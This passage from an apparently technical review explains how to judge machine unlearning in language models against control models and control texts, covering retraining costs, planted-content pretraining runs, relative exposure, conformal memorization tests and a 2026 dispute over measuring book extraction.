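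If the argument holds, matching a retrained model is not a sufficient goal for dangerous knowledge. The argument does not apply to privacy, which Shumailov and colleagues exclude. The control is still useful for measurement, because giving it the same prompt shows how much of the answer the prompt made possible. Shumailov and colleagues also say that no method can remove knowledge better than never training on it. That may be true of removal, but a developer can make a model less capable than the control by training it to refuse or by damaging related skills.

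The remaining objection is that some unlearning methods cannot reliably match the retrained model. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study methods that compute weight changes from the forget set alone. Developers usually train language models in stages, and two models can go through the same stages in different orders. Yu and colleagues define retrain equivalence as an average squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions of at most some tolerance ε.

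They prove their result for a simple linear model with more parameters than it needs, trained on two datasets in either order and then unlearned by gradient ascent. The two orders leave slightly different weights. Each unlearning step multiplies part of that difference by a factor greater than one, so after t steps, once t is large enough, the average squared difference d between the two models' predictions satisfies

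d ≥ c × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the step size. If both models were within ε of the same retrained model, d could be at most 4ε. Because the lower bound grows exponentially, it eventually passes 4ε, and at least one of the models must then have missed the target.

Long runs of gradient ascent ruin a language model, so Yu and colleagues also tested short ones. They trained Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, one of which was a set of refusals to unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last in training, and the researchers then unlearned them. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model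 and method they reported, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had been learned last. In a smaller experiment, they unlearned one wording of an unsafe answer, and a second wording also became unlikely after only two of the six training orders.

Radić and colleagues reach a similar limit with a different argument. For example, a program that learns only the smallest number in its data would learn 3 from both {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9}. After the 3 is deleted, the right answer is 5 for the first set and 8 for the second, but an unlearning method given only the model and the deleted number cannot determine which answer is correct.

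Both results mean that methods using only the forget set cannot, in general, match the retrained model. Neither result covers methods that also use the retain set. A tester can still measure how far a particular unlearned model is from a control, and Yu and colleagues' experiments give a reason to do so, since a method that worked on one model may fail on another with a different training history. The control is also harder to build, because it should go through the same training stages as the base model in the same order. Otherwise, some of the difference between the two may come from the order rather than the forget set.

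The table gives the comparison for each purpose and the results that should count against the unlearning.

| Purpose | Comparison | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy (influence of the data) | Control trained without the person's data, compared in both directions and person by person | A score above or below the control's by more than the tolerance |
| Copyright | Control with no access to the work, with an upper limit only | Copying more than 2^k times as likely as from the control, for a k chosen in advance |
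| Dangerous knowledge | A limit on capability fixed in advance, with a control to show what removing the data would achieve | Capability above the limit, even if the control is equally capable |

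## Obtaining a control model

To get a control model, a tester usually has to either do another training run or accept a model that differs from the base model in more than the missing forget set. The options are listed roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Control | Cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining without the forget set | A complete pretraining run | The deletion misses copies; two runs differ by chance |
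| A second fine-tuning run, for content added in fine-tuning | A short training run | The starting model already knows the content |
| A pretraining run with planted or removed content | A pretraining run, shared by many experiments | Experiments in the same run affect each other |
| A model trained before the content existed | Testing only | The model also lacks everything else that is recent |
| A model from another family | Testing only | Almost everything differs, and the training data may be secret |
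| An estimate of the missing control's score | Testing only | The texts behind the estimate are easier or harder than the forget set |

### Full retraining

For exact unlearning, the developer deletes the forget set and its near-duplicates from the training data, trains a new model with the original code and settings, and repeats any later stages, such as training the model to follow instructions.

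A control model's training should differ from the original model's only in the forget set and by chance. The chance differences arise because training starts from random weights and takes documents in a random order. A developer can use the same starting weights and order for both models, but deleting a document moves all the later text forward, so the two models train on different batches from that point on. Replacing the document with unrelated text of the same length keeps the later batches the same.

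Some models with billions of parameters are small enough to retrain, although Shankar and colleagues call retraining at that scale computationally infeasible. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained an open model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens in 15 days, using one machine with eight H100 graphics processors. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters and proportionally more data would need several weeks on 16 such machines. Even with enough computing power, an outside tester usually can't retrain a commercial model, because its training data is not public.

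Two methods can produce a control model with less compute than retraining from scratch. A developer who saved copies of the model during training can restart from the last one made before any of the forget set appeared. This helps if the forget set appeared late in training, but most developers shuffle their data, which spreads a large forget set over the whole run. The other method is to split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the model whose shard contained the forget set. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024), which tests unlearning on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, leaves this method out because splitting the data makes language models worse, especially when there are many shards.

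The main danger is incomplete deletion, because surviving copies raise C and make the excess look too small.

### Adding the content only in fine-tuning

Many benchmarks avoid pretraining a separate control model by adding the content during fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset. Researchers take a pretrained model that doesn't know the content and fine-tune one copy on both the forget set and the retain set, and another copy, the control, on the retain set alone. TOFU and MUSE both get their controls this way.

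The two models share their architecture, tokenizer and pretrained weights, and differ only in a short final training run. That run takes little enough compute to repeat several times with different random seeds.

The design fails if the starting model was already trained on the content, as it may have been with any published book. The researcher should run the test on the starting model before fine-tuning it. A large forget set can also distort the comparison. If it makes up half of a fine-tuning dataset of questions and answers, the control is trained on only half as many examples of that format, and may score lower for that reason alone. Replacing the removed questions with others in the same format helps.

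Papers often call this control "retrained", so readers have to check which data the retraining covered. For example, *Second-Order Information Matters* describes its retraining benchmark as five passes over the retained data. This is practical for a fine-tuning dataset but hardly for a modern pretraining corpus.

A fine-tuned control doesn't help with content that a model learned in pretraining, where unlearning is needed most. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) points out that when a model learned unwanted text in fine-tuning, the developer can often just fine-tune again without it.

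### Planting or removing content in pretraining

One pretraining run can serve many experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo 2 1B, an open model with public training data and code, and conducted ten experiments during that run. The experiments together changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training data. The new model had the same architecture and random starting weights as the original and trained on the same batches in the same order, apart from the changed text.

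They also matched the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The new model followed the original's schedule for the first 90,000 of its 100,000 steps, and then the rate fell to zero. The original had trained for much longer, so they took its checkpoint from step 90,000 and finished training it in the same way.

Either the original model or the new one can be the control, depending on the experiment. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted invented facts and benchmark answers in the new model's data, so the original is the control for those experiments. For their experiment on word-for-word completion, they instead removed text from the new model's data, so the new model is the control.

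To choose what to remove, they repeated Liu and colleagues' completion test on the original model's step-90,000 checkpoint, again with a 25-token prompt and 25 tokens to complete. They sampled 1,000 of the passages that the checkpoint completed exactly and replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy of one with a sequence from an unused part of the corpus. They also searched the data for the other nine experiments, in case it reintroduced any of the passages. The removal changed 1.1 billion tokens, although the passages add up to only about 50,000, so some of them must have been very common.

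The new model still completed 74.4% of the passages according to the main results, but the supplement gives the share only as above 60%. Both figures are well above Liu and colleagues' 40%, and Bordt and Pawelczyk don't explain the difference. Their examples, a software licence and a genealogy page, are templates, like most of the passages still completed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Stricter deletion would therefore probably have lowered the share here too.

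The original completed more of the passages at the checkpoint that Bordt and Pawelczyk used to select them than at any other point in training. The finished original therefore scores below 100%, so comparing 74.4% with 100% would overstate the gap between B and C, which is less than 25.6 points.

When experiments share a training run, one may change the result of another. To test for this, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained an existing checkpoint on text that included about 1% of one experiment's data, then measured the outcomes of the other experiments. They repeated this for each dataset and found no significant effects of one experiment on another. The test can detect such effects. When they applied it to benchmarks, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They say the method doesn't suit the removal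 experiment, presumably because adding text for a few steps can't imitate leaving it out.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built paired models for studying memorization. The core of their suite is four pairs, one for each combination of 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. In each pair, the *standard* model trained on English web text, and the *perturbed* model trained on the same text in nearly the same order, but with book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions inserted between documents. The standard model is therefore a control for everything they inserted. They chose at random how many copies of each text to insert, from none to 256. The insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Training the whole suite took about 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s.

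Wei and colleagues checked for interference by training three more models, each with only one kind of content: copyrighted-style text, personal information or benchmark questions. Each matched the full perturbed model on its own kind of content.

They then tried three unlearning methods on the largest perturbed model. The forget set was half of the texts that they had inserted 256 times, and the model was supposed to keep the other half. The standard model's score was the target for the texts to forget, and the perturbed model's original score was the target for the texts to keep. No method reached both targets. All three moved the model's scores towards the standard model's on both halves, so they also removed knowledge of similar texts.

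A researcher who plants content has to plant enough copies to make a measurable difference. In the largest perturbed model, a test based on the model's loss could barely distinguish book passages inserted once from passages left out, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 256 copies, the score was 1. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that planting benchmark questions four times raised accuracy on them by about one percentage point, while planting them 144 times raised it by 19. If B is only one point above C, a researcher can't tell from the pair whether unlearning worked.

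### Does fine-tuned content behave like pretrained content?

Fine-tuning places the forget set at the very end of training, which affects how well the model remembers it. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the texts only during a particular half or quarter of the run. The finished model had not memorized texts inserted in the first quarter, but it had memorized those inserted in the last quarter more than a model trained on them throughout. Bordt and Pawelczyk likewise found that a model's predictions for a single batch improved soon after it trained on that batch, then returned to the level of a model that had never trained on it.

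A model has no time to forget fine-tuned content, so a benchmark built on it may make unlearning look harder than it would be for text the model saw early in pretraining. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that the most recently learned refusals were usually the slowest to unlearn.

Other differences may make fine-tuned content easier to remove. In pretraining, a fact often appears in several wordings. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies. When there were many copies of each biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at giving personal details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. Removing one wording of a fact may therefore have less effect on a model that learned the fact from many wordings.

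Content learned in pretraining also resembles much of what the model should keep. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to unlearn two kinds of text from a translation model. Unlearning random ten-character strings hardly affected the translations, though one pass did not remove the strings completely. Unlearning ordinary sentence pairs quickly made the translations worse. A test on invented or random content may therefore understate the damage from removing ordinary text.

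These effects work in opposite directions, and none of these experiments compares how well the same method removes the same forget set after fine-tuning and after pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk have made one such comparison possible by adding MUSE's news articles to their model's pretraining data, but they report no results for those articles. For now, success on fine-tuned content shows that a method can work, but it is weak evidence of how much content would remain if the model had learned it in pretraining.

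### Older models and models from other families

If a novel came out in 2025, a model whose training data ended in 2024 can't have trained on it. The best choice is an earlier release of the same model, at the same size. This control needs no extra training, and its data also excludes reviews, summaries and quotations of the novel, which are hard to find by searching.

An older model's training data excludes too much for some claims. For example, a developer may want a model to forget one news article about an election. A model from before the election doesn't know who won, but one retrained without the article would know from other coverage. Using the older model as the control makes C too low, and the excess then includes everything the unlearned model learned from the other articles. The older model is a suitable control for the claim that the unlearned model knows nothing about the election,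 but not for the claim that the article no longer influences the unlearned model.

Choosing a control model by date can cause other errors. Parts of a book may have appeared online before publication, and a developer may fine-tune a model on text newer than its stated cutoff. An older model may also do worse on a newer text simply because the text mentions people and products absent from its training data.

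A model from another family is an even weaker control, because its developers may have used different data, architecture and training methods. A shared architecture is not enough to make a model a good control. Wei and colleagues based their models on the architecture of Meta's Llama 3, but Llama 3 would be a poor control for them. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, at least 30 times as many as they used, and its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for theirs. When tokenizers differ, probabilities per token are not comparable, so the tester has to compare whole answers or the probability of the whole passage.

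If several models from other families certainly never saw the text, are no more capable than the unlearned model and score about as high, memory is not needed to explain the unlearned model's score. If they all score much lower, the gap may come from memory or from any other difference between the models.

### Estimating the missing control's score

Without a control model, a tester can estimate the score one would get from how the base model handles texts it never saw. Baluta and colleagues first define a measure that needs a control model, then a substitute that doesn't.

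Let ℓ(M, x) be the loss of model M on text x, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that M gives to x. A low loss means that the model finds the text likely. Let R be a set of reference texts that none of the models trained on. For each reference text r, they compute the share of the combined loss that comes from x, and they average these shares:

g(x; M) = average over r in R of ℓ(M, x) / [ℓ(M, x) + ℓ(M, r)]

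If the model finds x about as likely as the reference texts, g is about 0.5. If x has a loss of 10 and the reference texts have losses of 40, g is 10/50, or 0.2. The *generalized exposure* of x, written here with logarithms to base 2, is

GenEx(x) = log₂ g(x; control) − log₂ g(x; unlearned)

In theory, each g is an average over many training runs. When g is 0.5 for the control and 0.2 for the unlearned model, the generalized exposure is about 1.3, and the unlearned model still favours the text. Zero means the two models have the same g, and a negative value is a sign of over-forgetting.

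*Relative exposure* replaces the control's term. For each forgotten text x, the tester collects a set S of similar texts that were not in the training data, and computes their average g under the base model:

RelEx(x) = log₂ [average over s in S of g(s; base)] − log₂ g(x; unlearned)

This assumes that the base model treats these similar texts as a control would treat x, since neither model has seen the text it is given. Baluta and colleagues tested this on a translation model with 220 million parameters, for which they had also trained a control. They found that relative exposure tracked generalized exposure well for ordinary sentence pairs, but they didn't show this for random strings or large general-purpose models.

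The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the similar texts match x. Suppose x consists mostly of stock phrases, so a control would give it a g of 0.4, and the unlearned model also gives it 0.4. The true exposure is zero. If the similar texts are less formulaic and average 0.6, the estimated relative exposure is about 0.58, and successful unlearning looks incomplete. The opposite error occurs when training on the forget set also made the similar texts more likely. Their g under the base model is then too low, and the estimated relative exposure can be too low to reveal what the model still remembers. Baluta and colleagues therefore expect the approximation to work better when the forget set is small.

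The average can also be good when the match to the control is poor. After unlearning, scores across Baluta and colleagues' forget set were distributed very differently from those under the control. The measure also doesn't show whether the model still works, because g does not change if unlearning doubles the loss on every text.

*Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* uses a simpler estimate called *approximate retraining*. The researchers collected unseen texts from the same domain as the forget set and used the original model's score on them as C. The original model was Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tokens predicted correctly, with the last column calculated from the other three.

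| Forget set | B | Estimated C | U after gradient ascent | (U − C)/(B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 research papers | 69.02 | 68.98 | 68.79 | −4.75 |
| 2,000 code files | 80.65 | 72.91 | 78.19 | 0.68 |
| 100 books | 55.26 | 50.65 | 52.47 | 0.39 |

The first ratio is meaningless because B and C differ by only 0.04 points. Either the model had hardly memorized the papers, or the unseen papers were easier and hid the memorization. A membership inference test also scored close to chance, but it used the same unseen papers for comparison, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

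For the code files, about two thirds of the base model's advantage seems to remain. But perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text's tokens lower probability on average, was 2.40 for the base model, 3.42 for the estimated control and 3.53 for the unlearned model. By this measure, the unlearning went slightly too far. Gradient ascent may have made a few tokens extremely unlikely, which raises perplexity sharply, while the model still predicted most of the others. A tester who reported only one of these measures could conclude that the model had forgotten too little or slightly too much, depending on the measure.

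The estimate also does not account for copies. Programmers reuse code, so a model retrained without the 2,000 files might still have seen parts of them elsewhere. If a real control predicted 77% of the tokens, the excess would fall from 5.3 points to 1.2. The same problem arises with a famous book, because the base model's score on an obscure unseen book does not show how much a control would know from quotations and reviews. The sample may also be too small, since the estimate for books uses only 50 unseen ones.

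### Checking a control

A tester should first search the control's training data for exact copies of the content, near-duplicates and, if the claim is about knowledge, derived material such as summaries, reviews and study guides. Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert, and confirmed by hand that nearly all the matches were genuine. This shows that they removed little by mistake, but it doesn't show how many copies the search missed. A tester can look for missed copies by asking the control for details that nobody could guess. For example, the biographies in *Hubble* contain long random identifiers, and a control that produced one would almost certainly have seen the biography.

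The control should also match the base model in size, amount of training data and later training stages. For example, the version of OLMo 2 1B trained on 210 billion tokens correctly answered 41.4% of the questions in a trivia benchmark, while the version trained on 4 trillion tokens answered 50.0%. If the first version were used as the control for the second, part of this gap could be mistaken for memory of the forget set.

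Testing both models on unrelated tasks can reveal such a mismatch. Bordt and Pawelczyk's two models scored 55.51% and 55.15% on 10,000 benchmark questions that neither had trained on, a difference small enough to be chance. Their losses on unseen text were also nearly equal, at 2.6088 and 2.6100. The tasks should not be too close to the forget set, because training on the forget set may change the results. Wei and colleagues inserted some questions from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, into one model's training data. That model then did worse on the benchmark's other questions than the standard model did.

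An invented example shows what happens when a tester skips these checks. A developer applies unlearning to a model to remove a novel, and the tester's only control is a smaller model from another family that never saw the novel. The table also includes a properly matched control, which the tester doesn't have. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Questions about the novel | Questions about another novel that none of the models saw |
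|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 43 |
| Unlearned model | 41 | 42 |
| Matched control | 40 | 43 |
| Weaker control | 22 | 25 |

Against the matched control, the excess is 1 point and the normalised excess is 0.03, so the unlearning worked. Against the weaker control, the excess is 19 points and the normalised excess is 0.33, and the tester would wrongly report that a third of the knowledge was still there. The second column shows that the weaker control is 17 points behind on a novel that neither model has seen, so nearly all of the apparent memory is a difference in general ability. A control that is too capable can instead hide knowledge that remains.

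Finally, the tester should train several controls with different random seeds if possible. Baluta and colleagues averaged over three when they measured how strongly their model had memorized individual examples. Giving both models the same starting weights and data order, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did, removes much of the chance variation, but one such pair doesn't show how much the result would change with different weights or a different order. In a trial of ten training steps, reordering the data seemed to change the loss more than adding the data for all the experiments did. If three controls score 36, 40 and 44, an unlearned model that scores 41 is within their range, but a tester who had trained only the first control would report an excess of 5 points.

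## Using control texts when no control model exists

If nobody can retrain the model and no earlier version is suitable, a tester can compare the model's scores on the forget set with its scores on *control texts*, which resemble the forget set but which the model can't have seen. Baluta and colleagues use unseen texts to estimate the average score of the missing control model. A tester may also need to know how high a single passage's score must be before the passage's predictability no longer explains it well. Cooper and colleagues use a *conformal test*, which sets this threshold from the scores of the control texts and limits how often unseen text will exceed it.

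### The conformal test

The tester works through these steps:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding and the scoring rule before looking at any scores. A common score is the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens of a passage, produces exactly the next 50. Software can calculate it directly, without generating any text.
2. Collect N control texts in the same way as the *candidates*, the texts under test. They should share the candidates' source, format and length. For older Wikipedia entries, the controls could be entries from after the end of the model's training data.
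3. Score the controls and the candidates by the same procedure.
4. Choose an error rate α, the largest share of unseen texts that the tester is willing to mistake for memorized ones. This choice must not depend on the scores.
5. Calculate a p-value for each candidate s, and claim that the model memorized s only if the p-value is α or less.

The formula for the p-value is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

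If the model never saw the candidate and the tester picked it the same way as the controls, its score is another draw from the same pool. It is therefore equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all N + 1 scores, and has a 1% chance of landing in the top 10 of 1,000. The 1s in the formula count the candidate itself.

With 999 controls and an error rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. A candidate that scores above the threshold has at most nine controls at or above its own score, so its p-value is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. A candidate that ties with the tenth-highest control fails because its p-value is at least 11/1,000.

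With 49 controls, a tester can't make a claim at a 1% error rate, because even a candidate that beats every control has a p-value of 1/50, or 2%. The tester needs at least 99 controls for an error rate of 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies when a tester ranks the model under test among control models. With 256 control models, the smallest possible error rate is about 0.4%.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. For 95% of sets of 999 independently drawn controls, the share of unseen texts that would pass is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Collecting more controls narrows this range.

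The error rate also applies to one candidate at a time. If a tester checks 1,000 passages at 1%, about ten will pass even if the model never saw any of them. To keep the chance of any false claim among the 1,000 below 5%, the simplest correction requires 19,999 controls. Cooper and colleagues instead subtract the error rate from the share of candidates that pass, and call the result the *calibrated memorization rate*. If 8% of the passages pass at an error rate of 1%, the calibrated rate is 7%. This is an estimate for the whole group and doesn't identify which passages passed by chance.

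### What the "repeat after me" prompt shows

When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages from its prompt, it exactly copied 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones. Suppose a tester uses the unseen passages as controls and scores each exact copy 1 and everything else 0. About 2,118 of the 3,000 controls score 1, so a training passage that the model copied has a p-value of 2,119/3,001, or 0.71. That is too high to support a claim of memorization at any sensible error rate.

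The comparison works only if the controls get the same kind of prompt as the candidates. If the tester put the whole passage in the prompt for the candidates but only its first half for the controls, few controls would score 1, and copying from the prompt would look like memory.

In 2021, the first study to extract training data from a large language model excluded prompts that can give the answer away. To do that, researchers have to recognise every kind of prompt that can do so. A conformal test doesn't require this, because anything that raises the scores of seen and unseen text equally also raises the threshold. Cooper and colleagues found the same problem in a published method that searches for prompts automatically, because the method also worked on a sports quotation from after the model's training cutoff.

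### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues then applied the test to OLMo 2 32B as it was before instruction training. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended. The controls were 5,000 passages from 2024 entries. The model received 50 tokens and had to produce the next 10 or the next 50 exactly, with greedy decoding.

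| Length to complete | Training passages completed | Error rate set by the controls | Error rate as a share of completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

Someone who tested only the training passages would have reported the whole 7.54% as extraction. The model completes text it never saw often enough to account for about 24% of those apparent extractions, so that share can be counted as false positives, though the comparison doesn't show which ones they are. At 50 tokens, the model completed only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so the 5% is an overestimate.

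Greedy decoding only shows whether the model completes a passage, but with probabilities the tester can choose the error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, the probability threshold was 0.95 for 10-token passages and 0.0000089 for 50-token passages. The 10-token threshold is so high because some unseen passages of that length are predictable enough to have a probability near 1, which almost never happens with 50 tokens.

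At these thresholds, the calibrated memorization rate was 1.06% for 10-token passages and 2.64% for 50-token passages. The longer passages gave more evidence of memorization, even though the model reproduced far fewer of them. A tester looking for leftover wording should therefore prefer long passages, even if the rate of exact completions is low.

A control dated after the cutoff may still contain text the model has seen, because new entries reuse old text. Cooper and colleagues found 12 controls with reused text among the 5,000. At the strictest error rate that 5,000 controls allow, the threshold is the highest control score, so one contaminated control can determine it. Removing the 12 raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

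Contamination makes the test miss memorized text. Poor matching can cause false positives: if the 2024 entries are harder to predict than older ones, for example, the threshold is too low, and more unmemorized candidates exceed it than the stated error rate allows.

### Books published after the cutoff

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measures how much of a single book a model memorized, using overlapping windows of 100 tokens that start every 10 characters. The first 50 tokens are the prompt, and the score is the probability of the next 50. The study counts a window as extracted if this probability is at least 0.1%, which means an average of about 87% per token.

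To check that unseen text doesn't reach such scores, the study used two kinds of *negative control*, which are runs of the procedure where memory can't explain a success. One tests the same model on books published after its training cutoff. The other tests the original books on a model that didn't train on them. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers the second control weaker because the other model may be worse at predicting text.

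The researchers had chosen their threshold themselves and used these controls to check it. Cooper and colleagues later used control books to set the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, they paired four books in the training data with newer books by the same authors. They set the threshold for each pair at the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Share of the book above it |
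|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none (one window) |

A probability threshold of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is equivalent to an average of about 38% per token. Unseen prose rarely reaches even that average, because a 50-token passage usually includes a word to which the model assigns a low probability.

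The thresholds are so low that most of the memorized text would never appear in practice. A 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text is above the threshold, but sampling would reproduce only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The 12.3% figure is more useful for a copyright test of what users can get out of the model, while the 68.5% figure matters for a claim that unlearning removed the book from the weights.

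The thresholds for books have no known error rate, because the overlapping windows are not independent samples and each threshold depends on the single most predictable passage in one control book. Cooper and colleagues therefore also report results with each threshold raised 100,000-fold. The shares fall to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Because the shares change so little, the control book would have to be a very poor match to explain the results.

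Quotations need more care here than in the Wikipedia test, because one famous line in the control book could raise the threshold to nearly 1. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes *The Hunger Games*. The researchers removed such passages from the controls only after tracing them to an earlier source and having a person check each one.

Some books have no closely matching control text. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester would have to use recent mysteries by other writers or a broad sample of new prose. For such books, Cooper and colleagues suggest taking the highest threshold from several control books and stating that the match is loose.

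### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

A 2026 dispute shows how much a missing control text can matter. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, including unbroken stretches of more than 460 words.

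The percentage is the paper's measure of *book memorization coverage*. The researchers generated 100 outputs for each passage and compared every output with the whole book. A word in the book counts as covered if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in an output. Because the summary in a prompt can contain phrases from the book, they first removed any run of five or more words that the output shared with the prompt.

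Fine-tuning on an author's novels might merely teach the model to write like that author. To test this, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by 32 other authors. Average coverage was still 49%. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels gave similar results on the one book they tested, *The Handmaid's Tale*, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories gave much lower ones. They conclude that fine-tuning on real books gives the models access to text memorized in pretraining.

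Cooper, also the first author of the conformal-test paper, published a critique in September 2026 after people involved in copyright disputes asked about the results. Cooper accepts that the longest stretches are genuine extraction but argues that the coverage figures are not a valid measure of memorization.

One objection is that five words are too few. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because capable models often produce short phrases by chance. The procedure also generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which creates many chances for accidental matches.

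The other problem is that the summaries may leak the text. Suppose a novel contains the words "Anna and her brother walked to the harbour", and the summary mentions that Anna takes her brother along to the old harbour after supper. A model given this summary could easily write the original eight words without having seen the novel. The filter wouldn't catch the summary, because it shares no run of five words with the novel.

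The Murakami experiment rules out the fine-tuning novels as the source of the matches, but they could still come from the prompt, since the models received a summary of every passage. The experiment with machine-written stories doesn't settle the matter either, because it changes only the fine-tuning data. A negative control has to change whether the model could have seen the tested book. Cooper also points out that fine-tuning on those stories raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest matching run stayed at 18 words. If 19.4% coverage means almost no extraction here, the same figure in another experiment can't show that a model memorized a fifth of a book.

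Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training cutoffs. If these books had 40% coverage, predictability and leakage could explain most of the 49% average. The objections would be much weaker if coverage were only 5%.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, but a different version of their paper from the one Cooper quotes contains evidence on both points. It breaks the matches down by length, which Cooper had criticised the paper for not doing. In the tests on other authors' books, 76.6% of the covered words are in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% are in runs of 50 or more. Multiplying the 5.6% by the average coverage suggests that long runs make up only about 3% of a typical book. There are exceptions, such as *Coraline*. GPT-4o produced 69% of it in runs of at least 50 words, which no summary could have supplied.

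The same version adds two controls, which compare the tested books with unrelated books and with outputs generated for unrelated books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues report much less overlap in these controls than in their main results. This is good evidence that common phrases aren't the main explanation for the overlap. The controls don't address leakage, because a summary of another book doesn't contain the names and events in the tested one.

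The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the model memorized some books extensively. For a typical book, most of the coverage comes from short runs, so estimating how much the model memorized requires comparing the results with those for a book it never saw.

### Testing an unlearned model

Cooper and colleagues developed the conformal test for ordinary models, but a tester can apply it to an unlearned model by using passages from the forget set as candidates. The tester then checks whether the model still assigns those passages a higher probability than the control texts.

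If the controls are well matched and clearly more passages pass the threshold than the error rate allows, the model still contains memorized text. That text may come from copies in the retain set rather than from the forget set. To show the influence of particular data, as in a privacy request, the tester still needs a control model or a search of the retain set for copies.

A passage that doesn't clear the threshold may still be in the weights, and another prompt might bring it out. Or the model may never have memorized it strongly enough for this test to detect. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama 3.1's training data and nobody had tried to unlearn it, yet only one of its windows cleared the threshold. A developer who falsely claimed to have removed that book could therefore have passed the test.

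The tester should therefore run the test on the base model first. Suppose the test has an error rate of 1%, and 400 of 1,000 forget-set passages clear the threshold in the base model but only 30 do after unlearning. Chance would account for about 10 of the 30, so the test can probably still detect around 20 passages in the model. Unlearning clearly affected most of the other passages detected in the base model, but the result doesn't establish whether it erased them or only made them harder to retrieve.

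Unlearning can also make the controls a poorer match for the candidates. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen, with 999 controls and an error rate of 1%.

| Model | Threshold (tenth-highest control score) | Score of a forget-set passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | Clears the threshold |
| After unlearning that damages the whole model | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁵ | Clears the threshold |
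| After unlearning that pushes down only the forget set | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ | Doesn't clear it |

In the damaged model, all text has become less likely. A tester who reused the base model's threshold of 10⁻²⁰ would conclude that the passage was no longer detectable, although it is still 100,000 times as likely as the damaged model's threshold. Each model needs its own threshold, since thresholds differ widely even between ordinary models. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the threshold was 10⁻²⁴ for the larger Llama model and 10⁻³⁶ for the one with 8 billion parameters.

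In the last row, the model's training targeted this passage but not the controls. The passage is therefore no longer comparable to text the model never saw, and the model may still remember it despite its low score. A tester can check whether the score is too low by replacing "at least as high as" in the formula with "no higher than". A small p-value then means that the passage is suspiciously unlikely, which is a sign of over-forgetting.

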